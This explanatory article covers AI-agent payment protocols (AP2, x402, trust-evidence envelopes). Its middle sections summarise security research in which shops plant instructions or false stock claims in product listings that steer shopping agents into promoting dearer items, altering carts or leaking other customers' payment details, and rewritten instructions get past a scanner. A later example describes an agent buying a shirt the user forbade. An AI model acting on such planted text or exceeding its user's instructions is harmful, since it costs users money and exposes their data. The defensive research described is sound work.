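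Three days later the price drops to $29, and the shop signs a checkout. The agent writes the two closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. It sends the wallet both payment mandates, open and closed, and the shop both checkout mandates. The wallet's rule is

accept = (user signed the open mandate) AND (closed mandate has the signature of the agent it names) AND (closed mandate contains the open one's hash) AND (payee is on the list) AND (amount ≤ $30).

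The shop similarly checks the item and its own name, and compares the checkout hash. The payment processor checks the payment mandates again. If any of them finds a limit its software doesn't recognise, it must treat that limit as violated. The shop can then ask for the user to return and approve the finished order.

The standard limits don't cover everything the user might care about, though developers may define others. They list acceptable products by item number, so they can't express "any blue shirt under $30" unless the agent lists the shirts before the user leaves. They also don't cover the delivery address, so a dishonest router could still redirect the parcel unless the shop ships only to the address on the user's account.

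A hijacked agent might also use the same open mandates twice. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting them again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected, and suggests keeping the agent's key behind ordinary code that enforces this rule. Wallets and card networks may reject a second attempt, but they don't have to.

The documentation requires the $30 limit to be written in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that confused dollars and cents could read a $30 limit as 30 cents or as $3,000.

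### When the agent's company signs for the user

In both of these orders, the user has their own key. It belongs to a digital credential that an issuer such as a bank could provide. The shop and the wallet trust the issuer to ensure that the key can't produce a signature without the user's approval. The same credential can work with many agents.

For users without such a credential, AP2 offers the trusted agent provider model. The company behind the agent shows the terms on its own approval screen and signs with its own key:

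| Record | Whose key signs it | Whose key, if the agent's company signs for the user | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's checkout | Shop | Shop | Shop, by comparing hashes |
| Closed mandates, user present | User | Agent's company | Shop; wallet and processor |
| Open mandates, user away | User | Agent's company | Shop; wallet and processor |
| Closed mandates, user away | Agent | Agent | Shop; wallet and processor |
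| Checkout receipt | Shop | Shop | Anyone settling a dispute |
| Payment receipt | Processor | Processor | Anyone settling a dispute |

In the third column, a valid signature means the company claims the user agreed. Shops and wallets have to decide which companies to believe, and each new company has to win their trust separately. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for shopping and checkout, helps them find the right key. Its *AP2 Mandates* requires each such company to publish at least one key in its profile.

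AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach and to use it only through the approval screen. A shop can't tell whether the company does so. A thief who stole the company's key could forge the consent of all its customers, rather than of one person, as with a user's own key. A break-in like the one at LiteLLM in October could produce valid signatures on orders that nobody approved.

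If a user disputes the $29 charge, an investigator can collect the two mandates and the two receipts, recalculate the hashes and show that all four concern the same order. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how the investigator obtains them, and it lets the card networks decide who pays for a disputed charge. It also doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, which is the main subject of the three studies.

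### Ten trials with basketball shoes

The earliest of the three appeared in January 2026, before version 0.2. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system that followed AP2's user-present procedure. Its four agents all ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the customer data was invented. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

In one attack, a dishonest shop hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as an instruction. The product came first in none of the ten trials without the hidden instruction and in all ten trials with it. In six of those last ten, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand.

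In the other attack, a dishonest user tried to get another customer's stored details from the agent. The agent disclosed them in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. A mandate can't prevent this kind of leak. The wallet should have checked which customer was logged in and refused to release another customer's details, whatever the agent requested.

Ten trials give only a rough idea of how often an attack works. Two leaks in ten trials are consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 51%. The ranking result is clearer, but an attack with a 75% success rate would still succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time. The study used one model and one shopping request, and it tested no defence. It also counted the attack as a success if the product reached the top of the list, even though the user could still have turned it down.

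### A $50 camera for $80

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 in August. They traced an order from the exchange of keys to the storage of receipts, and compared five ways of arranging the agents and tools. This produced a list of 48 threats. They scored each threat with the formula

score = (technical severity + agent risk) / 2 × 0.97.

Both inputs run from 0 to 10. The agent risk includes how independently the agent acts, among other things. The factor of 0.97 applies to attacks that researchers have demonstrated but criminals are not known to have used. Poisoned text that reaches the agent before signing scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2, and a score of 7.0 or higher counts as high. Eight of the 48 threats reached that level in at least one arrangement.

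The scores assume no defences are in place, so they rank the threats rather than predict losses. They seem repeatable, since eight other specialists scored a sample of the threats and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original.

The researchers demonstrated all eight high-risk threats in five staged attacks. In one, a user who is about to leave asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The agent's company has carelessly loosened the instructions for the component that checks draft mandates against the user's request. A dishonest shop then claims the purchase may need "headroom" of up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies this into the open payment mandate. The approval screen shows the $80 as a margin for checkout, the user accepts it, and the shop later charges $80. Every signature is valid, and the order is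 within the limits the user signed.

The attacker needs a lot of luck, including a user who approves a screen that mentions $80. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and indicate when the mandate allows payment to anyone. It should also reject a maximum above the one the user stated.

Another demonstration exploits the risk information that accompanies a payment mandate. In Google's sample code, the agent fills in this field itself and nobody checks the source. A fraudster with a stolen card could run their own agent and have it report a low risk and a completed identity check, and the wallet and the processor might then skip the real check. Aviv and colleagues want the field to come from an authorised source, such as the approval screen, and to be part of the signed mandate.

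The study also reports that version 0.2 fixes some earlier weaknesses, notably by adding defences against replay, the reuse of an old mandate. One of the staged attacks gets around these defences by directing the agent to a lookalike address that differs from the real one by a single character. The service there supports only version 0.1, so the agent falls back to the older rules. Software that checks for an exact match with the real address would stop this attack, just as it would catch the extra hyphen in LiteLLM's lookalike repository.

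Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own. They report no success rates for the five attacks and don't name the model behind their agents. Their study therefore shows that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work against a company's real service.

### Facts that steer an agent

The September study provides such rates, at least for Google's sample software. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran the sample system from version 0.2 without changing its code. They used the user-present shopping agent and assumed that everyone was honest except one shop, which controlled its own product descriptions. They tried three kinds of misleading text:

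| What the shop's text does | What counts as success | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another customer | The agent fetches that customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| Tells the agent to alter the cart | The signed cart doesn't match the listing or the request | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Makes a claim about stock or product versions | The agent recommends the dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% of 90 trials |

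The claim about stock contains no instruction. In the shirt order, a shop might sell one blue shirt for $18 and another for $29. The agent reads in the listing that the maker has withdrawn the $18 shirt and replaced it with the $29 one, believes this, and proposes the $29 shirt. The user sees a real shirt at its real price, within the $30 limit, and approves it. All the signatures are valid and all the hashes match, even though the $18 shirt was available the whole time.

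Developers train models to ignore instructions that arrive in outside text, but this sentence contains no instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 trials (8%) and acted on a factual claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the comparison is only approximate.

False claims misled all 17 Google models in the study, at rates from 23% to 73%. Larger models were not reliably safer, and two of Google's Pro models were misled 62% and 67% of the time. The rate was 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which typically questioned the claim or suggested checking the stock with the shop. The same weakness appeared in two agent systems unrelated to AP2, where the claim changed the choice in 30 of 30 trials and 29 of 30, compared with none of 30 when it was absent.

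Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, and it never did so when the page lacked the claim. Google's filter apparently covers what users type but not what the assistant reads. The test covered only recommendations, not purchases.

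The headline rates are for a persistent attacker facing no defence. The researchers improved the wording of their attacks over three rounds, raising the success rate of the customer lookup from 32% to 60% to 90%, and of the altered cart from 14% to 34% to 56%. The 73% counts recommendations, not completed orders, and comes from a newer model than the other two figures. On the older model, false claims succeeded only 23% of the time. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, so they also had to trust the router and its suppliers to run the models they requested.

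Louck and colleagues' 56% doesn't contradict the 100% that Debi and colleagues reported, because the two groups measured different outcomes, although both call the attack "Branded Whisper". Debi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it put a product at the top of a list, while Louck and colleagues required a signed cart with something wrong in it, which is harder to achieve. Louck and colleagues also write that the earlier study had no harmless baseline, but Debi and colleagues' paper now reports one, the ten trials without the hidden instruction.

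### Checking the cart against the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which has a separate measure for each attack.

To protect the customer lookup, A-VIP no longer lets the agent specify whose payment methods to retrieve. The agent supplies only the current session number, and the wallet identifies the customer from the login. The wallet then returns a single-use token that works only for this cart and shop. The researchers used a program called a model checker to confirm that these rules hold in every sequence of steps it explored.

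To protect the cart, the agent's software records each product and price when the shop displays it. It later compares the signed cart with this record:

accept = (every item was on display at this price) AND (quantity ≤ quantity requested) AND (currency matches) AND (total = sum of the lines) AND (payee is the shop that displayed the item).

Tax and delivery can appear as separate lines. The checks use only simple arithmetic and comparisons, so rewording the product description doesn't help an attacker. In the tests, the checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart and never rejected a legitimate one.

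The same checks accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false claims about stock, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. To catch such carts, A-VIP compares the cart with the cheapest product that meets the request. If the cart costs more and the user has set no budget, A-VIP asks the user to confirm. It did so for all 68.

The defence can interrupt people who want the better, more expensive product. Among 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, the software asked for confirmation in all 16 that stated no budget and in none of the 8 that stated one. If most purchases prompted this question, users would probably start to approve it without reading. The whole defence is fast enough to be practical, since it takes about 20 milliseconds of processor time in a typical purchase and needs no extra calls to a model.

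Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget removes the extra questions without reducing the protection. That is true of products that cost more than the budget. But in the shirt order, the user set a $30 limit, so A-VIP would ask no extra questions, and the false claim could still switch the user from the $18 shirt to the $29 one.

A-VIP also includes a scanner that looks for suspicious wording in product descriptions, which the researchers regard as a secondary measure. In a demanding test, the scanner wrongly flagged 12% of harmless texts. When the researchers had other AI models rewrite the malicious instructions to get past it, 79% of the rewritten instructions aimed at the cart succeeded.

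### The designers' answer

The three studies agree that a valid mandate shows what someone signed, but not that the agent's choice was free of manipulation. AP2's own *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every agent as a possible attacker. The designers say the limits in the open mandates keep the worst possible loss "strictly bounded". In the shirt example, the user might get the wrong shirt but would not pay more than $30 for it.

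Louck and colleagues tested part of this answer. Google's sample agent for purchases made while the user is away sets two limits, a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. The researchers applied both to manipulated orders from 27 models. The list stopped all 634 attempts to send the money elsewhere, and the maximum stopped all 534 inflated prices. Neither stopped any of the 597 orders that contained an extra item but kept the displayed total. AP2 also has a separate limit on items, which the researchers didn't test. If the user has signed that limit, it should block such an order.

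The spending limit stopped a switch to a more expensive product only when the limit was close to the price of the product the user wanted. So the designers are right that limits contain the damage, as long as someone sets them tightly. The sample agent for users who are present sets no limit, and developers who start from that code may not add one. The main safeguard is then the user's own check of the final cart, which can't reveal a cheaper shirt that the agent never mentioned.

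The customer lookup is outside this argument because the agent asks for payment methods before there is a mandate to limit it. Louck and colleagues reported this flaw to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer. When they published their paper, the fix was waiting for a change in other software, and the attack still worked on the sample system. Google was still reviewing their separate report on false claims about products.

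### Who vouches for the agent in other schemes

AP2 limits what an agent can do but doesn't establish whose agent it is or whether to trust it. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* leaves the surrounding shopping protocol to determine whether shops deal only with agents they trust.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, concentrates on proving an agent's identity to the shop's servers, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*. The shop then relies on the card network to tell known agents from unknown ones. This could help a retailer such as Walmart, which admits only approved agents. But a false product description can mislead a known agent as easily as an unknown one.

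Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. It keeps a protected log that shows what the user authorised, not whether the agent is trustworthy. Louck and colleagues point out that such a log helps settle a dispute after the purchase but doesn't prevent the purchase.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe announced in September 2025, connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout and to Stripe's payment system. In effect, the shop takes the word of the assistant's operator that a customer placed the order, and relies on Stripe for the payment token.

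It is hard to tell how much people use these schemes. As of August 2026, Aviv and colleagues knew of no complete public AP2 system. Google's sample programs only imitate payment companies. Purchases inside its Gemini assistant use UCP, and AP2 is an optional addition for agents that buy on their own. For the OpenAI and Stripe protocol, the best available clue is that Stripe recorded roughly $20 million in agent orders over the Black Friday weekend, though some of those may have come through other channels.

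The schemes may converge, because the companies behind them now work together in the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login and payment standards. Google donated AP2 to the alliance in April 2026, when it released version 0.2, and Verifiable Intent is moving there too. OpenAI and Stripe still run their own protocol, and Visa still runs its own. According to the alliance, people from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, and its agent authentication group began with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

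## x402 payments, which settle without a card network

Before buying the $29 shirt, the agent might pay a data service one cent for the shirt's price history to see whether the price is likely to fall. Card fees make such a small payment impractical. x402 is a protocol for paying in a stablecoin, a digital coin whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The payment settles on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, so it needs no bank or card network.

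Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released x402 in May 2025. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone almost unused since the 1990s. Coinbase has since given the protocol to the x402 Foundation, which began operating on 14 July 2026 with 40 members, according to its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation (2026). Members include Visa, Mastercard and American Express. The protocol may eventually carry card payments too. The x402 Foundation manages funding and business governance, while anyone can take part in the technical work (Linux Foundation, *The x402 Foundation*).

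### A one-cent data request

The seller usually relies on a facilitator, a company that checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain. The purchase takes nine messages:

| | From | To | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Seller | Request for the price history |
| 2 | Seller | Agent | Code 402, the price (one cent), the coin, the blockchain, the seller's address on it and a time limit |
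| 3 | Agent | Seller | The same request with a signed transfer |
| 4 | Seller | Facilitator | The signed transfer and the seller's terms, for checking |
| 5 | Facilitator | Seller | "Valid" or "invalid" |
| 6 | Seller | Facilitator | The transfer and terms again, for settlement |
| 7 | Facilitator | Blockchain | The signed transfer |
| 8 | Facilitator | Seller | Success or failure, with a transaction number |
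| 9 | Seller | Agent | The price history and a payment receipt |

The agent sends only two requests and receives two replies. Polygon, a blockchain network with its own facilitator, points out that the agent needs no account or contract with the seller.

In simplified form, the agent signs

transfer = signature(agent's address, seller's address, $0.01, valid from, valid until, nonce).

The coin's contract, a program on the blockchain that records who owns the coins, accepts each nonce only once. The facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fee, known as gas.

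### Four parties to trust

The facilitator can't raise the price or redirect the cent, because the agent's signature covers both the amount and the seller's address. But it could approve an invalid payment, fail to submit a valid one, or report a transfer that never happened. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) notes that the protocol doesn't force facilitators to behave correctly and that buyers can't verify whether they do. Sellers can protect themselves by looking up the transfer on the blockchain. Three companies handle about 71% of the volume, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so a fault at one facilitator could affect many sellers.

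After paying, the agent has to trust the seller to deliver. The seller could keep the cent and return an error or invented prices. Agents often choose sellers from a public catalogue, and in tests by Li and colleagues, one malicious listing with a carefully written description won 71.8% of the agents' choices.

The wallet, the software that holds the agent's key, has to enforce the user's spending limit, because each signature caps the amount of one payment but not how many payments the agent makes. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet that made about three payments a second for 52 days. At that pace, one-cent lookups would cost about $2,600 a day. An x402 payment doesn't by itself include a mandate, so it can't show that the user agreed to the spending.

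The issuer has to honour the coin. In practice the issuer is Circle, whose USDC made up 99.6% of the value that Hodge (2026) traced for the analysis company TRM Labs in *Who's Actually Paying?* Many of the payments run on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase controls. In *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), the Bitcoin news site TFTC therefore counts two trusted companies behind every such payment.

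### What the blockchain record proves

After settlement, anyone can confirm that the holder of a particular key authorised the transfer and that the coins reached the seller's address. Neither the agent nor the facilitator can alter the record.

The record does not identify who held the key. The user's own agent, a hijacked agent and a thief with a copied key would all leave the same kind of record. Public registries let people declare which agent addresses are theirs, but Hodge reports that most don't and that nobody verifies the claims.

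The record also doesn't show what the cent paid for, because the request and the reply stay off the blockchain. An investigator can't tell from the record whether the seller sent anything or whether the price history was accurate.

Classifying a transfer as x402 is an inference, because other services use the same kind of signed transfer. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports $772 million of such transfers on Base over 280 days, of which known x402 facilitators submitted $44 million.

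### One payment, 248 deliveries

Three security studies of x402 appeared between May and July 2026. Many of the flaws they describe arise because a purchase can be complete on the seller's web server but not on the blockchain, or the reverse.

Li and colleagues repeatedly sent the same signed transfer to a live service and received 248 deliveries for one payment. The coin's contract would have accepted the transfer only once, but a server that keeps no list of used payments can answer every request. At one cent per delivery, the seller would have given away $2.48 of data for one cent. To prevent this, the server can record each payment and the item it bought before delivering, then reject any reuse of that payment.

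Some sellers also deliver too early, sending the data as soon as the facilitator calls the transfer valid (message 5) instead of waiting for settlement. In the same study's tests, up to 5.18% of payments failed after delivery even though the facilitator was honest. For sales on Base, the study recommends waiting for at least 3 blocks (batches of transactions) for items under $1 and at least 12 for items over $10. A new block arrives about every two seconds, so the minimum wait is about 6 or 24 seconds, which is slow for a data request.

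Buyers can lose money as well. Anyone who sees the signed transfer on its way to the seller, such as the operator of a relay that decrypts web traffic, can submit it to the blockchain first. The cent still reaches the seller, but the facilitator's attempt then fails because the nonce has already been used. The server treats the request as unpaid and requests payment again. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a test version of Base.

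*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* examines a gap in the payment signature, which doesn't name the item being bought. An agent can sign a payment for one item and attach it to a request for another at the same price. Coinbase's protocol relies on the seller's software to prevent this, but the official software often didn't. The Python and TypeScript versions did not check the item. The Java version compared it with a field that the buyer could edit because the signature doesn't cover it. The Go version left the check to the facilitator. The seller still receives the right amount, so the direct loss may be small, but the payment is poor evidence of what the agent bought.

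Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions. They drew up eight security rules, such as rejecting expired payments and reporting success only after settlement. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the 49 violations amounted to 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The most serious let an attacker hide extra instructions in a payment and take the facilitator's own funds.

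The sellers' software also had faults. Coinbase's official package for the Flask web framework, for example, released the data after the first check even if settlement later failed. Wang and colleagues reported the problems privately, and Coinbase and other companies made changes.

The study also found that facilitators had spent more than $202,000 on transaction fees, including $5,800 lost on payments that failed. Some of those failures may have been attacks, but an attack and an honest mistake look the same on the blockchain.

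### How much of the traffic is real

Hodge traced $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements through known facilitators from May 2025 to early September 2026. After he removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained.

Ordinary scripts can use x402 too, so he applied two tests to estimate the share that came from AI agents. The looser test counted any payer whose payments were small and varied in price, and gave 7.5%, or about $1.9 million over the whole period. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either a public registration or purchases from more than one seller, and gave 0.6%, or about $150,000. Both tests exclude an agent that keeps buying the same one-cent lookup, so the true share could be higher.

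Ling and colleagues traced the money in 136.7 million settlements on Base up to June 2026. About 21% were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. These could be fake trades or transfers between one company's own accounts, so they aren't evidence of independent customers. The remaining 15% may include real purchases.

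At most $20.3 million of the payments could be genuine, because the rest were provably fake. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. The gap is wide because most recipients are anonymous. Fake traffic is also cheap to produce, since facilitators pay the transaction fees.

More recently, Bitquery counted all payments of this technical type on five blockchains in August 2026, whether or not they involved a known facilitator. These payments totaled $2.59 billion, but 88% of that passed through one service that moves coins between blockchains. Two repeating loops accounted for 83% of the payments small enough to look like an agent's. That left about 2.2 million payments a month, spread over thousands of buyers and sellers.

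### Low fees and no chargeback

An x402 transfer is effectively final once it settles. The basic protocol has no way to return the money, so a buyer who receives bad data has to ask the seller for a refund. With a card payment, the issuer can reverse the charge after a dispute, under rules the card networks set.

In exchange, very small payments become possible. BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members* (2026) blames card minimums for making payments under a dollar unworkable. By contrast, the 136.7 million settlements on Base cost about $355,583 in transaction fees, or

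355,583 / 136,708,672 ≈ $0.0026 each.

This is about a quarter of a cent, or a quarter of the price of a one-cent lookup. Most facilitators absorb the cost and add no fee of their own to the payment. If they stopped absorbing it, the smallest purchases would become noticeably more expensive.

Whether a refund system is worth having depends on the price. Suppose that 5% of purchases go wrong, that refunds always work, and that a refundable payment needs one extra transaction at the same $0.0026. The system pays for itself when

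0.05 × price > $0.0026,

or when the price is above about five cents. For the price history, the buyer would lose only a twentieth of a cent per purchase on average without refunds, so the protection would cost more than it saved. For a $29 shirt, the average loss would be $1.45. The second case already matters, because payments above $1 make up 95% of the value that x402 moves on Base, according to the Chainalysis figures in the TFTC article.

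### Holding the money in escrow

In May 2026 the x402 project accepted a design for refundable payments called authCapture. A1igator (2026), in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, proposed it on behalf of x402r, a project that works on refunds for x402. The agent signs a transfer as before, but the coins go into escrow, which here means a contract on the blockchain that holds them until someone decides what happens next. The main outcomes are:

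- **Capture:** the seller receives the money.
- **Void:** the money returns to the buyer before capture.
- **Refund:** the buyer gets the money back after capture.
- **Reclaim:** the buyer takes back money that nobody captured before the deadline.

A faster version pays the seller immediately, so any refund has to come from the seller, a marketplace or a deposit the seller has put up. A1igator argues that this suits sellers with few refunds, who don't want to wait for their money.

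The design leaves open who should decide on a refund. In the public discussion, a reviewer, phdargen, wanted the facilitator to decide, so that a buyer could understand the whole process from the seller's first reply. A1igator objected that this would require far more trust in the facilitator, contrary to x402's principle that facilitators may move money only as the buyer intends. The accepted design allows a different decision-maker to be named for each payment, such as a company or another contract. An agent therefore has to judge whether that party is fair before it pays, and may need separate instructions for claiming a refund.

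The reviewer also said the basic scheme already guarantees that a buyer pays nothing if the server fails. That guarantee does not hold when an outside attacker submits the transfer first, because the money moves and the server still refuses to deliver.

Shops already use the escrow contracts that authCapture builds on. In August 2026 they authorised 168,506 payments on Base and refunded 70, or about 4 in 10,000. Bitquery concludes that buyers are keeping what they bought, but the figure could also mean that refunds are hard to get. The main processor charged 1%, which would be 29 cents on the shirt, and the payments it charged for averaged about $32. These figures cover merchant checkout in general, not only purchases by agents. Coinbase now sells a payment service that can capture, void and refund payments, and can also give an x402 agent a payment link.

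OpenZeppelin (2026) describes ERC-8183, an emerging standard for holding payment for an agent's job in escrow. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* discusses A402, a proposal to use attested hardware to close the gap between checking a payment and settling it. *x402-refund-receipt* (2026) proposes a standard record for refunds, so that other companies can see that a payment was reversed. It is an individual draft with no official standing and expires on 1 December 2026.

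## Proposals for linking the records of different companies

Whoever decides on a refund has to know what the user asked the agent to do, which can be hard to establish. In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop can show an order from the user's account, the agent's company can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge.

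All three records may be accurate, but none shows that this charge came from that task. The user or a different agent with access to the account might have placed the order.

### Five requirements for a linked chain

Luitel encountered a similar problem in doctoral research that used data-breach records to follow organisations over time. When an organisation's identifier changed between records, its history was split into separate parts. In an agent purchase, the shop may recognise the agent's company but not the particular agent, and the payment service may use a different label for the same customer.

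Matching records by price and time is a poor substitute for a shared identifier. Suppose the agent's company sends this shop 30 orders an hour for $29 shirts, at random moments, and differences between the two companies' clocks allow a match only to within a two-minute window. On average, one other order falls in the same window, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. Luitel lists five things that a reliable chain of records needs:

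- a verifiable tie between the user's account, the agent at that time and the task
- limits that apply to this task
- verifiable links between the records of the whole transaction
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later alteration.

For the shirt, the agent's company would keep the user's original words and translate them into limits that other companies' software can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and don't pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. The company would then sign a record linking the account, the agent and the task, which the shop could check before accepting an order.

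Some of these pieces already exist. A shop that required a mandate signed with the user's key would have refused this order, because the user never signed one. Luitel's case arises when a shop accepts an ordinary access token.

### The trust-evidence envelope

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) proposes a common container, called a trust-evidence envelope, for different companies' records. Each envelope covers one action that a user or company has delegated to an agent.

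They begin with a test of whether a claim needs an envelope at all. Take the claim that the user allowed this agent to buy this shirt. It needs evidence from outside the company that makes it if three conditions all hold:

1. The claim depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
2. Somebody has to act on the claim without letting the party that makes it also control all the evidence for it.
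3. People must still be able to check or dispute the claim after a failure, such as a cancelled permission, an outage or a conflict between records.

The shirt order meets all three conditions. The agent's company holds the instruction and the shop holds the order. The shop has to decide whether to accept the order, and shouldn't have to take the agent company's word that the user consented. The user may dispute the charge weeks later. By contrast, a company that checks its own agent's request against its own rules can rely on its internal log, because the first condition isn't met.

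The test depends on who controls the keys, rules and records, not on whether data crosses a network. A claim that passes needs formats and procedures that both sides can use, but it doesn't need a central database or a single authority.

The envelope starts with a manifest, which identifies the task, the participants, the action, who will rely on the records and where to send a complaint. Nobody may edit a manifest, so a correction creates a new version that refers to the old one. Each party then adds its own signed statements, and each statement identifies the manifest version it belongs to. The company that wrote the manifest cannot control what the others add. Large or private evidence can stay with its owner, in which case the statement contains only a reference and, where possible, a hash.

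An envelope for the forbidden shirt might look like this, with invented times:

| Record | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Agent's company | Task number, user's account, agent, shop, payment service, address for complaints |
| 1. Authority | User | Search for shirts under $30 from 10:00 to 10:15; buy nothing |
| 2. Decision | Agent's company | 10:06: software checked the purchase call and allowed it |
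| 3. Order | Shop | 10:07: accepted one shirt at $29, with a valid token |
| 4. Charge | Payment service | 10:07: charged $29 for that order |
| 5. Status | Agent's company | 10:20: cancelled the agent's access |
| 6. Disclosure | Agent's company | The bank's copy omits the rest of the user's conversation |
| 7. Challenge | User | Disputes records 2 to 4 because record 1 forbids buying; asks for $29 back |
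| 8. Ruling | Agreed adjudicator | Outcome and any right of appeal |

An investigator could now follow the charge back to the task and see that record 2 contradicts record 1, so the fault appears to lie in the agent company's own check. The envelope doesn't settle who owes the $29, because Li and Xia leave fault and legal consequences to contracts, laws and adjudicators.

The shop could have prevented the purchase by reading record 1 before it created record 3. In simplified form, its rule would be

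accept = (issuer is trusted) AND (signature is valid) AND (manifest matches the order) AND (action is within the authority) AND (authority is in force) AND (no required record is missing).

The fourth condition fails here. The shop could then refuse the order, hold it or ask the user. Li and Xia want the parties to agree beforehand on what happens when a check fails or a service it needs is offline.

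### Conflicting records

Suppose instead that the agent's company has a signed record that it blocked the purchase, while the shop has a signed record of the order. Li and Xia discuss a similar conflict between a customer and a service provider. Neither company can overwrite the other's statement. Whoever disputes a statement adds a challenge that identifies it and gives the grounds, the counter-evidence, the remedy sought and a deadline for the reply.

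A verifier then compares the identifiers, times and sequence of events with any independent record, such as the payment service's. If that doesn't settle the dispute, it stays marked as unresolved and goes to the adjudicator. The contested statements remain in the envelope after the ruling.

Cancelled permissions need particular care because a permission that is invalid today may have been valid when the agent used it. Suppose a user allows a purchase but cancels the permission at 10:05, the agent places the order at 10:07, and the cancellation reaches the shop at 10:10. The envelope can preserve all three times, but the parties have to decide under their own rules who bears the cost of the delay.

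A company can also sign a false account, which Li and Xia call evidence laundering. If the agent's company signed the authority record on the user's behalf and wrote "one purchase up to $30", every later record would match it. The user's own signature or a separately held copy of the instruction could expose the lie. A company might also leave out a damaging record or show different versions to different parties, so the envelope needs an outside witness, such as a transparency log. No record format will reveal the truth if all the accepted sources collude.

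### A design that nobody has tested

Li and Xia present a design without a prototype or measurements. They apply it to three imagined cases and propose a test for anyone who builds it. The tester would set the correct answers in advance and then introduce faults, such as altered statements, missing records and cancelled credentials. A verifier with no access to the system's private data would have to decide correctly whether to accept each item, reject it, call it uncertain or pass it to an adjudicator.

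One of the proposed scores is

independent verification = statements the verifier accepts / valid statements required.

If a test of the shirt order required six valid statements and the verifier could accept only five, the score would be 5/6, or about 83%. Whatever its score, the system would also have to pass each of four separate tests, on authority, decisions, independent checking and the handling of failures.

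Cost may be a bigger obstacle than the format. Companies would have to protect keys, store evidence and answer challenges. Li and Xia note that the company paying for the evidence may not be the one that benefits. In the shirt case, the agent's company would do much of the work, while the shop and the user would get most of the protection.

### A chain from training data to output

The envelope can name the model, but it doesn't require the model's whole history. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records that runs

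training data → weights → compressed copy (optional) → deployment → output.

Each record includes a hash of the previous record. The last signature covers hashes of the user's request and the model's output, along with the model's name, the hash of its weights, the time and a nonce. In Luitel's case, that signature could show whether the model returned a call to buy the shirt. If the signed output contained only a search, the purchase call would more likely have come from the router or the orchestration layer. The largest providers don't sign their models' tool calls today.

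The record of the training data uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the documents in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. A developer can then prove that one document was in the dataset without revealing the others. Sharif's example has 15 million documents, so the proof needs about

log₂(15,000,000) ≈ 24

hashes. This would help after someone had identified a poisoned web page. But the tree offers no similarly short proof that a document was absent, and a developer with something to hide could decline to produce proofs. The record also has fields for the licences and for the results of a search for poison, and these contain whatever the developer enters.

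The chain has no separate step for a second company that trains an existing model further, so it would need an extension to connect Cursor's Composer 2 to Moonshot's original training. Sharif recommends that providers replace the keys that sign outputs at least monthly and leave the old public keys online for another 30 days. A user who disputed a charge after three months might therefore depend on the provider's archive to check the signature.

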